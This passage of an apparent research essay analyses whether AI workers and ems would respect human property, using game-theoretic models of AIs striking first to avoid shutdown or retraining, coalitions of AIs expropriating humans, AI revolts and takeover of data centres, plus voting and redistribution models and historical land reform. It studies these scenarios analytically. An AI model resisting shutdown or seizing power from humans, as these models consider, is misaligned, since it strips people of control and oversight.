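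AI owners might also settle on a different rule. Assadi considers one under which a single superintelligent AI owns everything, but this requires one system to outgrow the rest of the world very quickly by improving its own software. In January 2026 Assadi gave such explosive growth a 5 to 10 percent chance.

AIs that coordinate far better than humans might respect only one another's property. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have secrets or cannot bind their future selves. They could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one of them might hide a back door in it. This argument is weaker for em clans, because copies with the same aims have little to hide from each other, though rival clans would still have to bargain.

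Assadi adds that a gap in sophistication need not lead to robbery, since Amazon does not rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach. But police and courts that Amazon does not control protect the ice cream seller. Humans could rely on the same protection only if the AIs running the courts wanted to provide it.

The third possibility, that AIs exclude humans simply for being human, is the hardest to rule out. Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These rough guesses leave out milder losses. Assadi also expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property.

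### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property, but for a different reason. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, start from the law as it stands, under which a company may delete or retrain any AI system whose goals differ from its own. Such an AI has reason to strike first, and humans who know this have reason to strike before it does. "Attack" here means an attempt to disempower the other side for good, which for humans includes shutting the AI down. The payoffs are:

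| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it does not, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from Assadi's coordination game because each side would attack even if it were sure that the other would not.

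Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract never to fight would be worthless, since the winner of a war would control the courts. But small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time, are enforceable. In their model, each side gains 3 units from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

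Salib and Goldstein leave impatience out of their model, and suggest in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before peace became the better choice. That is too optimistic. Postponing an attack by one exchange earns an AI 3 but delays a prize of 5,000. If waiting one exchange reduces the prize's value to the AI by more than 0.06 percent, the AI loses more than 3 by waiting, and should attack at once however many exchanges lie ahead. Salib and Goldstein say that their numbers are only illustrative, so this threshold is too. But the argument holds only if the gains from trade are large compared with the property at stake.

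Patience does not guarantee peace either. Even when trade is worth more than conquest, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would signal peaceful intentions and help both sides settle on trade.

If human labour becomes worthless, the gains from trade disappear. AIs might still buy land and other resources from humans for a while, but once they had bought what they wanted, seizing the rest would again be their best strategy. Salib and Goldstein concede this. Conflict could also start earlier if both sides know which exchange will be the last. Neither has future trade to protect at that point, so each expects the other to attack then and has reason to strike sooner.

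They think trade could still last a long time because of comparative advantage. They imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips. It might hire people to look after its servers even if it could do the job better itself, because people don't use up chips. An AI that was short of energy wouldn't have this reason to hire people, since humans need energy too. It would do better to take over the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

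In a Malthusian economy, land and energy eventually run short. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight, because AIs that could easily coordinate with vast numbers of copies might no longer have reason to keep the peace. Their proposal therefore works best if governments prevent the population growth that leads to subsistence wages. It would help humans much less if trillions of AI workers already existed.

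The cost of fighting would still protect humans to some extent. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects to get 40 percent, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. Humans could keep something even if they were certain to lose. If a war would destroy 5 percent of all resources, AI workers would be better off leaving humans 4 percent than fighting. They mention in a footnote that humans could raise this cost with a "dead hand" system that destroys valuable resources after an AI takeover. Such a system would give AIs a strong reason to disarm humans first.

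### Does law depend on power or on sympathy?

The fact that people don't rob pensioners supports Hanson's argument only if fear of the consequences is what stops them. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, at first doubted that law could protect humans from much more powerful machines, then partly changed her mind. Grace describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants the group to abandon a minority has to recruit a majority in secret, and each person they approach has a reason to report them because keeping quiet about the plot is risky. Machines without feelings could have the same incentives, and could also foresee that they might be the next victims.

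But many people would refuse to rob a helpless minority even if they were certain to get away with it, so compassion might protect pensioners and left-handed people more than law does. Grace therefore suggests looking at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression was that even these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but she had not studied the question closely.

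A reader who commented on Hanson's post objected that genocide has not been rare in the past 200 years. The people who committed those genocides were capable of compassion, and law did not stop them. Hanson's theory can explain some of this, since he expects violence between groups that live apart and settle their disputes separately. But this means his argument gives humans reason to feel safe only while they stay integrated with the AI workers, and the difference in speed between them would make that difficult.

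Assadi uses hunter-gatherers as evidence that property does not rest on instinct. They generally expected a successful hunter to share the kill, and those who refused faced ridicule, then exile and sometimes murder. If humans had no inborn respect for large fortunes, modern property must depend on coordination, and AIs could coordinate in the same way. This is a good reply to the claim that only humans could respect property. But hunter-gatherers also coordinated, on a rule that nobody could keep more than the others would tolerate. AI workers at subsistence might prefer that rule to the modern one.

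Filan asked Assadi why the logic of precedent doesn't protect animals. Assadi answered with Grace's argument that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, for example, if people could explain the job to them. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so they can bargain. Filan replied that people eat pigs even though a pig also understands, in some sense, that it doesn't want to die.

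Assadi answered that pigs do not keep any bargain in return, and that most people have never considered that a stronger species might one day judge them by how they treated a weaker one. AIs will certainly know that stronger AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have considered this possibility, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat. "Perhaps I should go back to being vegetarian because of this argument", Assadi said. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that fear of setting a precedent is a weak motive when the victims clearly belong to a different group.

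### Taking from humans only

In the AXRP interview, Filan proposed such a line for AIs. Once humans contribute nothing to production, AIs could agree to cut out anyone who is useless and keep everyone else, so no working AI would have to feel threatened.

In reply, Assadi imagined three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing capability. An A that still has a job can expect newer systems to replace it. It will then own property but be useless, as humans are now, so it should oppose any rule that lets others rob the useless. Even a C that could never become obsolete might refrain from robbery, because the weaker AIs could go on strike or demand higher pay if they felt unsafe. Filan pointed out that the C's could instead destroy the weaker AIs and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck those computers first.

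A small game shows that whether AIs respect human property can depend on what would happen after humans lost it. Suppose there are three groups of AIs, where C is stronger than B, B is stronger than A, and A is stronger than humans. The stronger groups can rob the weakest one only if all of them join in. Each group wants more property but cares most about keeping what it has.

The game can be solved by working backward from the end. If only B and C had property, C would rob B. B can foresee this, so it refuses to help rob A, and the three kinds of AI live in peace. If humans also have property, A, B and C can safely rob them together, because they know that B would still protect A afterward. If there were a fourth kind of AI, weaker than A, it would be the next victim, so it would refuse to help and the humans would keep their property. With a fifth kind, the humans would lose it again.

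This contradicts the simple version of Hanson's argument. The tall people in his example are safe because nobody knows where the killing would end. A chain of possible victims does not protect humans if everyone can see that the chain would stop after them.

Real AI owners could not count the groups or predict one another this well, so they would have to weigh the gain against some risk. Suppose that humans own a share h of all wealth, and that seizing it destroys a share k of all wealth. Let q be the chance that each AI owner later loses everything because of the precedent. If AI owners divide the proceeds in proportion to their existing wealth, they gain on average when

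(1 − q)·(1 − k) > 1 − h

If the seizure destroys nothing, this simplifies to q < h. For example, when humans own 10 percent of all wealth, AI owners profit from seizing that share unless they see at least a 10 percent chance of becoming victims themselves.

| Human share of wealth | Risk that deters AI owners if seizure destroys nothing | Risk that deters them if it destroys 5% of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
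| 90% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | none needed |

AI workers would be most tempted to seize human property at the beginning, when humans own nearly everything, although humans would also be best able to defend themselves then. As wealth passes to AI owners, there is less to gain from taking what humans have left, so even a small doubt about whose property would be seized next is enough to protect it. The same reasoning applies to Earth's tiny share of the Sun's energy.

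This only helps if there is some doubt, and how much there is depends on how AIs describe the victims. Any AI that expects to become obsolete has reason to object to a rule that owners who do no useful work lose their property. But if the rule is that humans lose their property, q could be close to zero, even though both rules would take the same land from the same people. Grace worries about this kind of boundary. When a minority stands apart and no other division is as obvious, robbing it looks like a special case, and few people expect it to happen again.

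The American treatment of the Cherokees was a case of this kind. Assadi argues that President Andrew Jackson acted against his own country's interests by breaking treaties and taking Cherokee land, because other tribes then had little reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. But white Americans' own farms did not become noticeably less secure. The loss of trust mostly affected dealings with other tribes, who were Native Americans like the victims. If AIs took the property of all humans at once, there would be no other group of humans left for them to deal with.

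AIs might be able to erode human wealth without taking anyone's legal title to property. A reader commenting on Hanson's post about retirement contracts imagines 100 trillion AIs deciding to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidize everyone who already needed oxygen, but people born later would have to buy it at the market price. The rule would apply to everyone equally, and no AI would have reason to see it as a threat. The same commenter suggests that high inflation could wipe out old fortunes, though this would also hurt any AI that held its savings in money.

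Humans can blur the line between themselves and AIs by following Hanson's advice to mix with AIs under the same laws. Sharing investment funds with AI owners would also blur it, as sharing them with retired ems would. So would a wide range of AIs and of combinations of human and machine, which would make it harder to say who counts as human. Separate courts or currencies for AIs would make the line clearer. Assadi thinks that denying AIs property would make "AIs against humans" the obvious division.

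### Workers with nothing to lose

All these arguments concern AIs that have something to lose. Assadi writes that an AI without legal rights has "nothing to lose but its chains" and should therefore receive the right to own property. But an AI worker that owns itself and earns only enough to subsist could have every legal right and still own nothing else, and one owned by someone else has no earnings to save. Setting a precedent by robbing humans carries no risk for either worker, because neither has property that others could expropriate.

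Such a worker does have its own survival at stake. If a revolt cut production as sharply as in revolutionary Russia, workers who could only just pay for electricity would be the first to shut down, while richer AIs lived on their savings. Subsistence workers therefore have good reason to fear chaos, but much less reason to fear an orderly transfer of human property that keeps the power stations running.

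AI workers could gain a good deal from a revolt. In the earlier example of a field, five workers produce 30 sacks of grain, receive 2 sacks each and pay the remaining 20 as rent. If they took over the field, they could have 6 sacks each. If they spent the gain on copies instead, the field could support 15 workers at the same 2 sacks each, even though the extra ten added nothing to the harvest. A worker that cared only about its own comfort would therefore gain nothing lasting from a revolt unless copying stopped afterwards. But a lineage that wanted as many copies as possible would gain a great deal, and competition might well favour such lineages in the short run.

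Giving AI workers some property could make them more willing to respect human property. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. If AI workers respond similarly to incentives, humans could give each new worker a small stake in the funds that humans rely on. With unlimited copying, however, this would run into the same problem as an equal basic income. A thousand dollars for each of a trillion copies is more than all the wealth in the world today. Some workers would also sell their stake to pay for more copies of themselves, and their lineages would outgrow those that kept it.

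Giving the stake to whole lineages would be cheaper, and courts could then hold the lineages jointly liable. Salib and Goldstein similarly point out that courts can fine AIs only if AIs have money.

Rich AIs might defend human property against poor AIs, since a revolt by workers would threaten all owners. But suppose that humans own 20 percent of the land, AI owners have the other 80 percent, and the workers demand a fifth of all land in exchange for peace. The AI owners could meet this demand by giving away all of the humans' land and none of their own. If the AI owners and the workers controlled the legislature, they could do this legally.

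## Political economy models: redistribution when the poor are many

How much human property a legislature would want to take depends on who votes, what the voters earn and how much a tax would shrink the economy. Economists and political scientists have modeled these choices for human societies. Unlike AIs, the poor in these models cannot multiply at will or be switched off by the rich.

### The tax a poor majority wants

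*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) models a government that taxes everyone's earnings at one rate and pays everyone the same amount. People with below-average incomes can gain from this, and people with above-average incomes lose. Poorer voters want higher rates, so under majority rule the winning rate is the one preferred by the voter with the median income. The median voter doesn't want to take everything, because people work less when taxes are high, which leaves less to share.

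Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of MIT lecture notes, uses a shortcut in which a tax simply destroys some income, and destroys it faster as the rate rises. Suppose a tax at rate t destroys a fraction t²/2 of all income. A voter with income y, in a country where the average income is m, ends up with

(1 − t)·y + (t − t²/2)·m

A slightly higher rate costs this voter y and brings in (1 − t)·m. The two balance at

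t = 1 − y/m

A voter with half the average income wants a 50 percent tax, and a voter with no income wants 100 percent.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI workers for every human, each worker earns its running cost of $20,000 a year, and humans receive 90 percent of all income. The average human then gets $180 million a year, and the average income across humans and machines is about $200,000. The median voter is an AI worker with a tenth of the average income, so it would vote for a tax of about 90 percent. Each worker would then have about $101,000 and each human about $18 million, but the tax would reduce output by 40 percent.

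The size of the majority hardly affects the tax rate, which is 89 percent with ten AI workers per human instead of a thousand. The rate stays close to the owners' share of income, so if labour received 60 percent of output, as in the example based on Barnett's equation, the rate would be about 40 percent. Who the owners are doesn't affect it either. If humans received 10 percent of all income, rich AIs 50 percent and poor AI workers 40 percent, the workers would still want a tax of about 60 percent. Humans would therefore not face a lower tax rate if they lost their wealth to AI owners.

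In Meltzer and Richard's model, voters limit redistribution because taxed people work less. Taxing land rent removes this limit, because the amount of land stays the same whatever the tax. If a tax on rent destroys nothing, every voter with less than the average rent wants to tax away all of the rent. Meltzer and Richard left capital and property taxes out of their model, and these are the taxes that matter most to humans in a Malthusian economy. The theory also has a weak record among human voters, and *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* finds little support for it in data from American states.

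### If only humans vote

Meltzer and Richard attribute much of the growth of government to the spread of the vote, which moved the median voter down the income ranking. Governments could keep the median voter human by denying AI workers the vote. That would protect humans as a group much better than it would protect rich humans. If the median human owned a fiftieth of the mean human holding, and the payments went only to humans, the formula would give a tax of 98 percent.

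Human voters might prefer to tax the wages earned by AI workers. Meltzer and Richard observe that a pensioner with a large income from property has reason to support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property. Nearly all humans would be in roughly this position once they stopped working, and the wages would go to AI workers, who couldn't vote, or to the owners of those AIs.

Hanson preferred this kind of tax to a ban on ems. Total wealth would grow more slowly than with no tax, but faster than with no ems. He expected it to be hard to work out who had lost from the change and deserved the money, since political systems often miss deals that would benefit everybody. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on ems could provoke a revolt. His objection that the tax takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich depends on counting each copy separately. A clan of a billion copies earning $20,000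 each has a joint income of $20 trillion, though it spends nearly all of it on keeping its members alive.

Once wages have fallen to running cost, however, the money comes from the landowner instead of the workers. In the earlier example of a field, five AI workers who each need 2 sacks of grain produce 30 sacks, and the landowner keeps 20. If the government charges 2 sacks per worker, a worker has to add at least 4 sacks to be worth running. The fifth adds only 2, so nobody runs it. The other four produce 28 sacks and keep 2 each, the government collects 8, and the landowner's rent drops from 20 to 12. The landowner therefore pays the whole tax, and the four remaining workers are as poor as before.

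Hanson's objection therefore applies mainly to the early years, when ems still earn a surplus that can be taxed. Later, a tax on AI workers is in effect a tax on land. It could help human tenants a great deal by giving them some of the rent that their landlords would otherwise collect, but it would not help humans as a whole.

### One vote per copy

If AI workers could vote, people could create new voters by paying to run more copies, a problem that human democracies have never had. An AI worker that costs $20,000 a year to run costs about $2.30 an hour. If a country let every copy vote, a candidate 1.5 million votes behind could close the gap by running 1.5 million copies for one hour, at a cost of about $3.5 million.

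With a waiting period of a year, the candidate might need only to find each copy a job, because at a subsistence wage it can earn its own upkeep while it waits. If the candidate had to pay that upkeep, the cost would rise to $30 billion. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* described how cheap copying of minds makes it hard to keep three principles that most people believe in: everyone should have a vote, almost everyone should be free to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election.

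Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what people would do if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect that countries would change their constitutions to stop the side that could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning every election. One possible rule would make anyone who creates duplicates share a single vote with them. Under this rule, if a thousand em clans did most of the work, they would have a thousand votes against billions of human votes. Hanson noted in 1994 that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature, so a clan could still have some political influence.

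The rule fits ems better than trained AI, which has no original voter whose vote the copies could share. A company that makes AI workers has no vote either, so the workers would start with none. In *Ideas wanted*, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked the public how democracy could work among copies, and whether people should try to preserve it.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who may create such minds. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies, even if those copies are the moral equals of everyone else, because otherwise whoever made them would benefit from the crime.

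### Payments that raise numbers instead of living standards

Bostrom's argument about a common pool, from which every new mind receives a share, applies even if nobody is trying to win an election. Minds that tend to copy themselves receive more shares and become a growing part of the population, until the pool can't support any more minds.

The 90 percent tax raises about $99 million per human, and everyone, human or machine, receives about $99,000. A copy costs $20,000 to run, so making another is profitable even if it has no work to do. If the extra copies add nothing to output, their number grows until each payment has fallen to $20,000. There are then nearly 5,000 recipients per human. Most of them have no earnings and want the tax that raises the most money, which in this example is 100 percent. The higher rate supports about 50 more copies per human. The average human, who had $180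 million a year before the tax and $18 million just after the 90 percent tax, is left with $20,000, the same as everyone else.

The copies are no better off than before the tax. Doubling the fund would double their number and leave each with $20,000, which is why Shulman and Bostrom call such claims "effectively insatiable". Redistribution to the copies can therefore use up everything humans own without ending the demand for it. Human welfare states can reduce poverty because payments to poor families do not immediately multiply the number of poor families.

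Paying according to need would be worse still for humans. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. An official who wanted to do the most good with a limited budget would fund the digital minds instead of the human.

Bostrom proposed requiring whoever creates a copy to provide for it. Shulman and Bostrom mention enforcing this with a quota of permits or a bond that the creator posts in advance to cover the copy's needs. They argue that humans would accept similar rules for themselves if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a bond that paid $20,000 a year forever would have to be $400,000. Few subsistence workers could afford this, so a full bond would stop most copying and might also keep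 wages above subsistence.

But a government has to know about a copy before it can demand a bond. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society would need to govern what happens on any computer that can run a digital mind, including privately owned ones. They add that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run, not just in the very long run. If a government introduced an equal income before limiting copying, the new recipients might have enough votes to block the limits.

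### Concessions when revolt is a threat

Poor people without votes can still threaten the rich. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote to prevent revolution. Paying them would not have been enough, because the rich could have stopped paying once the unrest ended. The vote gave the poor power that lasted after the threat of revolution had passed.

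In the version in Acemoglu's notes, the rich receive a share θ of all income, and a revolution destroys a share μ of the economy for ever. The poor win any revolution they attempt and divide what remains. They start with 1 − θ of all income and would have 1 − μ afterwards, so revolution pays when

θ > μ

If humans received 90 percent of all income, AI workers would gain from any revolution that destroyed less than 90 percent of the economy. Humans could offer them money or votes to prevent a revolution, or suppress them by force.

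How well redistribution prevents a revolution depends on how often the workers can organize. Suppose they can organize in one year out of ten and value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's. Even if humans accepted the workers' favourite tax in every year when the workers could organize, this would prevent a revolution only if the revolution would destroy at least 84 percent of the economy. A permanent right to vote would prevent any revolution that would destroy more than about half of the economy, because the workers would then receive the revenue from the 90 percent tax in the other years too.

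But votes would cost humans 90 percent of their income every year, while they would need force only one year in ten. In this example they would prefer force even if it used up their entire income in those years. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) show more generally, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, that very unequal societies may end up under repressive rule, and that societies with intermediate inequality redistribute more than either very equal or very unequal ones. An economy in which a thousandth of the population receives 90 percent of the income is far more unequal than the intermediate case.

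The ability to switch workers off makes repression easier. A government that jails or kills human strikers loses their work and angers their families. The owner of a data centre could delete a rebellious copy and start another from a backup made before the rebellion. As long as humans controlled the hardware and could tell which copies to trust, they would have no selfish reason to offer AI workers votes or money.

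If AI workers ran the data centres and the police, humans could not use force, and concessions might not be enough. With the 90 percent tax, workers end up with about half of the economy's original income because the tax destroys so much of it. An orderly takeover that destroyed only 5 percent would leave them with 95 percent. In the model, no tax with such losses could give workers enough to prevent a takeover. A land tax, which destroys nothing, could match what they would gain by seizing the land, but only if it took all the rent.

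Copying also changes how long the threat of revolt lasts. Human crowds struggle to stay organized, whereas copies with shared aims might be able to revolt at any time. Humans could then never safely stop paying them, which would make promises of money more credible. In the example, payments would then be as effective as votes at preventing revolt.

Even a successful democratic reform might not shift power to the citizens. Acemoglu describes a second model in which a small landed elite spends money on lobbying, bribery or private force. When the citizens gain votes, each member of the elite has reason to spend more, and in the basic version the extra spending exactly cancels the citizens' advantage. Only the smaller group spends, because members of a large group leave the effort to others. If most AI workers belonged to a thousand clans that each acted as one, the clans could take the elite's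 position instead of human owners, since the eight billion humans would be the larger and less organized group.

Poor humans would lose whatever power they now have to threaten the rich. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites have always depended on other people's labour, and that capable AI and robots would end this dependence. The rich would then have no selfish reason to pay for a basic income or even to keep public schools open. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, but the revolution model implies it if strikes by humans disrupt nothing and robots do the policing. Humans without property would have to rely on kindness or on any voting rights the elite had not yet taken away.

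### Land that cannot leave and owners on the rise

Whether the rich tolerate democracy also depends on what kind of wealth they have. Boix (2015) argues in *Empirical Evidence*, a chapter on the conditions for democracy, that the rich can tolerate it more easily when inequality is low, which limits what the poor demand, and when assets can be moved. If a factory owner can take the machines abroad, voters have to keep taxes low or lose the revenue. Class conflict becomes intense when inequality is high and most wealth cannot be moved.

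A Malthusian economy moves towards the second case. Early on, much human wealth might consist of AI workers and software, which an owner could send to another country in seconds. As land and energy become scarce, more of the income goes to owners of assets that cannot be moved. Humans who sold their software companies to buy land, as a hedge against rising rents, would lose the ability to move that wealth out of reach of a tax.

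AI workers are software, so they can move easily between countries. This makes generous payments harder to sustain, since a country that paid every resident copy would attract copies from everywhere else. Any one country would also find it harder to deny them the vote or keep them from working, because they could move to countries with more favorable laws if their owners allowed it.

Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that the newly rich demand democracy because they want protection from a government that can take what they have earned. They think theories about the poor taxing the rich are wrong about where democracy comes from. Britain had a Gini coefficient of 0.51 in 1867, when Parliament extended the vote, largely because an urban middle class was pulling away from the poor. China's was only 0.24 in 1880 because nearly everyone was equally poor, and nobody outside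 the ruling group was rich enough to force a change.

Their model has a landed elite that takes part of everyone else's income, a rising middle class that can rebel, and a mass of poor people who, in the basic version, do nothing. The richer the middle class is compared with the elite, the more it has to lose to confiscation and the better its chances of winning. Unequal landownership makes a successful rebellion less likely, because it makes the elite stronger and more afraid of losing its land. If the middle class wins, it sets a flat tax and spends the money on public goods that benefit it at least as much as they benefit the old elite.

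If humans are the landed elite, the middle class consists of the few self-owning AI workers with savings. The number of subsistence workers doesn't affect the outcome. Davidson's suggestion that governments tax AI income at over 50 percent would then be risky, because AIs without votes could reasonably see the tax as expropriation worth rebelling over. Secure property rights for rich AIs would be an easier way to keep the peace. Humans might still do badly under the new government, which could leave their property alone but spend their taxes on power lines and data-centre cooling that would be of little use to them.

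Humans could also prevent an AI middle class from forming by refusing to let AI workers save, or by shutting down any that became too successful. British landlords had no such power over cotton manufacturers. But this works only if every important country does it, and if owners agree to switch off their most profitable workers.

### What the voters want

All these models assume that people want more income for themselves and care about their future. Meltzer and Richard's voters also like leisure, and taxation is limited because people work less when taxes rise. A trained AI worker with no wish for leisure would work just as hard at a tax rate of 90 percent. The limit would instead come from investors, who would pay for fewer copies if the government took most of what each one earned.

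Some digital minds might not want redistribution. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds whose wishes are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, and such voters would gain nothing from any tax. A worker that will exist for only an hour has no use for next year's payments unless it cares about its clan. Selection could still fill the electorate with voters who do want more income, because a lineage that wants more copies of itself can always use more income and will spend it on creating more voters who want the same thing.

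Designers could try to settle the matter in advance. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold human privileges and pass this wish on to their successors. They compare these privileges to the expensive support that societies already give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They are less sure that it is right to design voters to consent. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to using genetic engineering to guarantee that respect.

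Building consent into AI workers also gives power to whoever builds them. If a company made most of the workers and they all voted as it wished, its owners would in effect be the median voter. Their income would be far above average, so the formula would give a tax of zero, and humans who owned nothing would receive nothing. If the same thousand AI workers per human instead wanted income for themselves, the majority would vote for a 90 percent tax.

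## Historical evidence: poor majorities and propertied minorities

Poor majorities have seldom taken the property of rich minorities by voting. In most democracies the majority of voters earn less than the average, yet no democracy has taxed all income at close to 90 percent. Dictators, revolutionary parties or foreign armies carried out most of the large seizures, often soon after a war.

### Votes and taxes

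Even in theory, more unequal democracies need not redistribute more. In the formula from the previous section, the tax depends on how far the median voter's income falls below the average, and this gap is not always larger in a more unequal country. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two societies. In the first, a third of the people earn 2, a third earn 3 and a third earn 7. In the second, the thirds earn 0, 4 and 8. The average is 4 in both. The median voter in the first society earns 3 and, by the formula, wants a 25 percent tax. The second society is more unequal, but its median voter earns the average and wants no tax. Human owners could not count on this exception, because the median voter in a crowded AI economy would be a worker at subsistence.

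The four economists followed 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 and compared those that became democratic with those that did not. Democracy was associated with a long-run rise in tax revenue as a share of GDP of about 16 percent of its earlier level. In a simpler version of the estimate, the rise was only 2.4 percent of GDP. Revenue took about 15 years to peak. The association with inequality was weaker still. In one typical estimate, the Gini coefficient, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 2 points at first and by 3 in the long run, with a margin of error that included zero. The data on inequality are poor, and the economists present all these results as correlations.

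Poor majorities may gain little from the vote for several reasons. Rich people can lobby, hire armed men, back a coup or move their money abroad, and the middle class may receive most of what the government redistributes. Where a few families owned most of the land, inequality tended to rise after a country became democratic, probably because landowners still controlled much of politics. South Africa's black majority won the vote in 1994, and measured inequality then rose. In 2017 a government audit found that white South Africans, fewer than a tenth of the population, still owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals.

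This record is encouraging for human owners only if they can do what those landowners did. Humans would need AI lobbyists to lobby AI voters who think a thousand times faster than humans do, and they would have to trust those lobbyists.

### Who takes the land

*On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (2022) notes that democracies typically tax income and leave wealth largely untouched, because owners can block a redistribution of wealth more easily. This practice would protect owners less in a Malthusian economy, since workers at subsistence have no earnings to spare and most taxable income would be rent.

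Land reform, in which a government takes land from large owners and gives it to the people who farm it, is closer to what human owners have to fear. In *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, the political scientist Michael Albertus found that governments in 19 countries expropriated about 140 million hectares of private land between 1951 and 1990, roughly the combined area of Spain, France and Germany.

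| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Years of data, all countries together | 359 | 401 |
| Average share of farmland taken each year | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Chance that an extreme reform starts within five years | 6% | 24% |
| The same chance over 40 years, if the risk stays constant | 39% | 89% |

A reform counts as extreme if the government takes at least 3 percent of all farmland in one year. The last row extends the five-year figures to the length of a retirement, and even the democratic figure would worry most pensioners. But the figures come from an unusual time and place. Cuba took 73 percent of its land, and Nicaragua's revolutionaries took 63 percent of the farmland in a single year. After the Cuban revolution, the United States paid its neighbours to carry out milder reforms. The two largest reforms by elected governments, in Guatemala and Chile, both ended in military coups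 that returned much of the land to its old owners.

Dictators have often redistributed land to weaken a rival elite. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the Shah of Iran, whose 1963 reform helped make him more independent of the landed families. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* adds that such reforms are most likely when the elite is split. AI owners would fit this pattern well if they placated poor AI workers by giving them land taken from humans.

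Researchers disagree about whether autocracies redistribute more land than democracies. Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu (2019), in *The political economy of land reform enactments*, collected 372 major reforms in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010 and found that transitions to democracy made pro-poor reforms more likely. In a later book that also covers the world since 1900, Albertus still finds more redistribution under dictatorships. Part of the disagreement may arise because Bhattacharya and colleagues count laws, whereas the Latin American figures measure hectares, and an elected government can pass a land reform that it never carries out.

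### War, revolution and plague

In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, the Stanford historian Scheidel (2017) argues that over thousands of years only four things have greatly narrowed the gap between rich and poor: wars that mobilized whole societies, radical revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. Ordinary wars had no consistent effect. Peasant revolts were common and usually failed, while the communist revolutions that did level incomes killed people on the scale of the world wars. Land reform has reduced inequality most when it was backed by violence or the threat of it.

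Some of the shocks that reduced inequality in the past would work differently among AI workers. Plague raised wages because human populations took generations to recover. If a computer virus wiped out half of all AI workers, owners could restore the copies from backups on the same hardware. The collapse of a state hurt the rich most because they depended on its protection, and humans who could not defend themselves would depend on it even more. In the world wars, governments needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, and the wars did much to expand voting rights, trade unions and the welfare state. If AI workers did the fighting, any that owned themselves could ask for similar concessions, and humans would be the obvious people to tax.

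In *Richer and More Equal*, the Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström gives a more peaceful account than Scheidel's of how Western wealth became more equal. He argues that this happened mainly because ordinary people acquired wealth, not because the rich lost theirs. According to a review from the Independent Institute, homes and pension funds made up about a quarter of Western wealth in 1890 and nearly three quarters in 2010. This is a real objection to Scheidel, but it gives little reason to expect a similar outcome with AI workers. People bought those homes out of wages well above subsistence, which AI workers paid only their running cost could not do. Unless someone gave them a stake, they would never become the small owners who make large owners safer.

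### Living off people near subsistence

For most of recorded history, landowners lived off farmers who had little more than they needed to survive. These arrangements lasted for centuries, through famines and changes of dynasty. The economic historian Peter Lindert estimated that the richest 5 percent of English households held 73 percent of wealth in 1670 and 74 percent in 1875.

Population growth made such landowners richer, as it does in the example of the grain field. Clark (2002), in *Land rental values and the agrarian economy*, used rents on charity-owned land in England to estimate what farmland earned between 1500 and 1912. Income shifted rapidly from workers to landowners around 1600 and again around 1800, both times while the population was growing fast. At some point in the nineteenth century, wages began to rise faster than land rents. The centuries before then are probably the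 best historical evidence that a small class can live comfortably on rent in a Malthusian economy.

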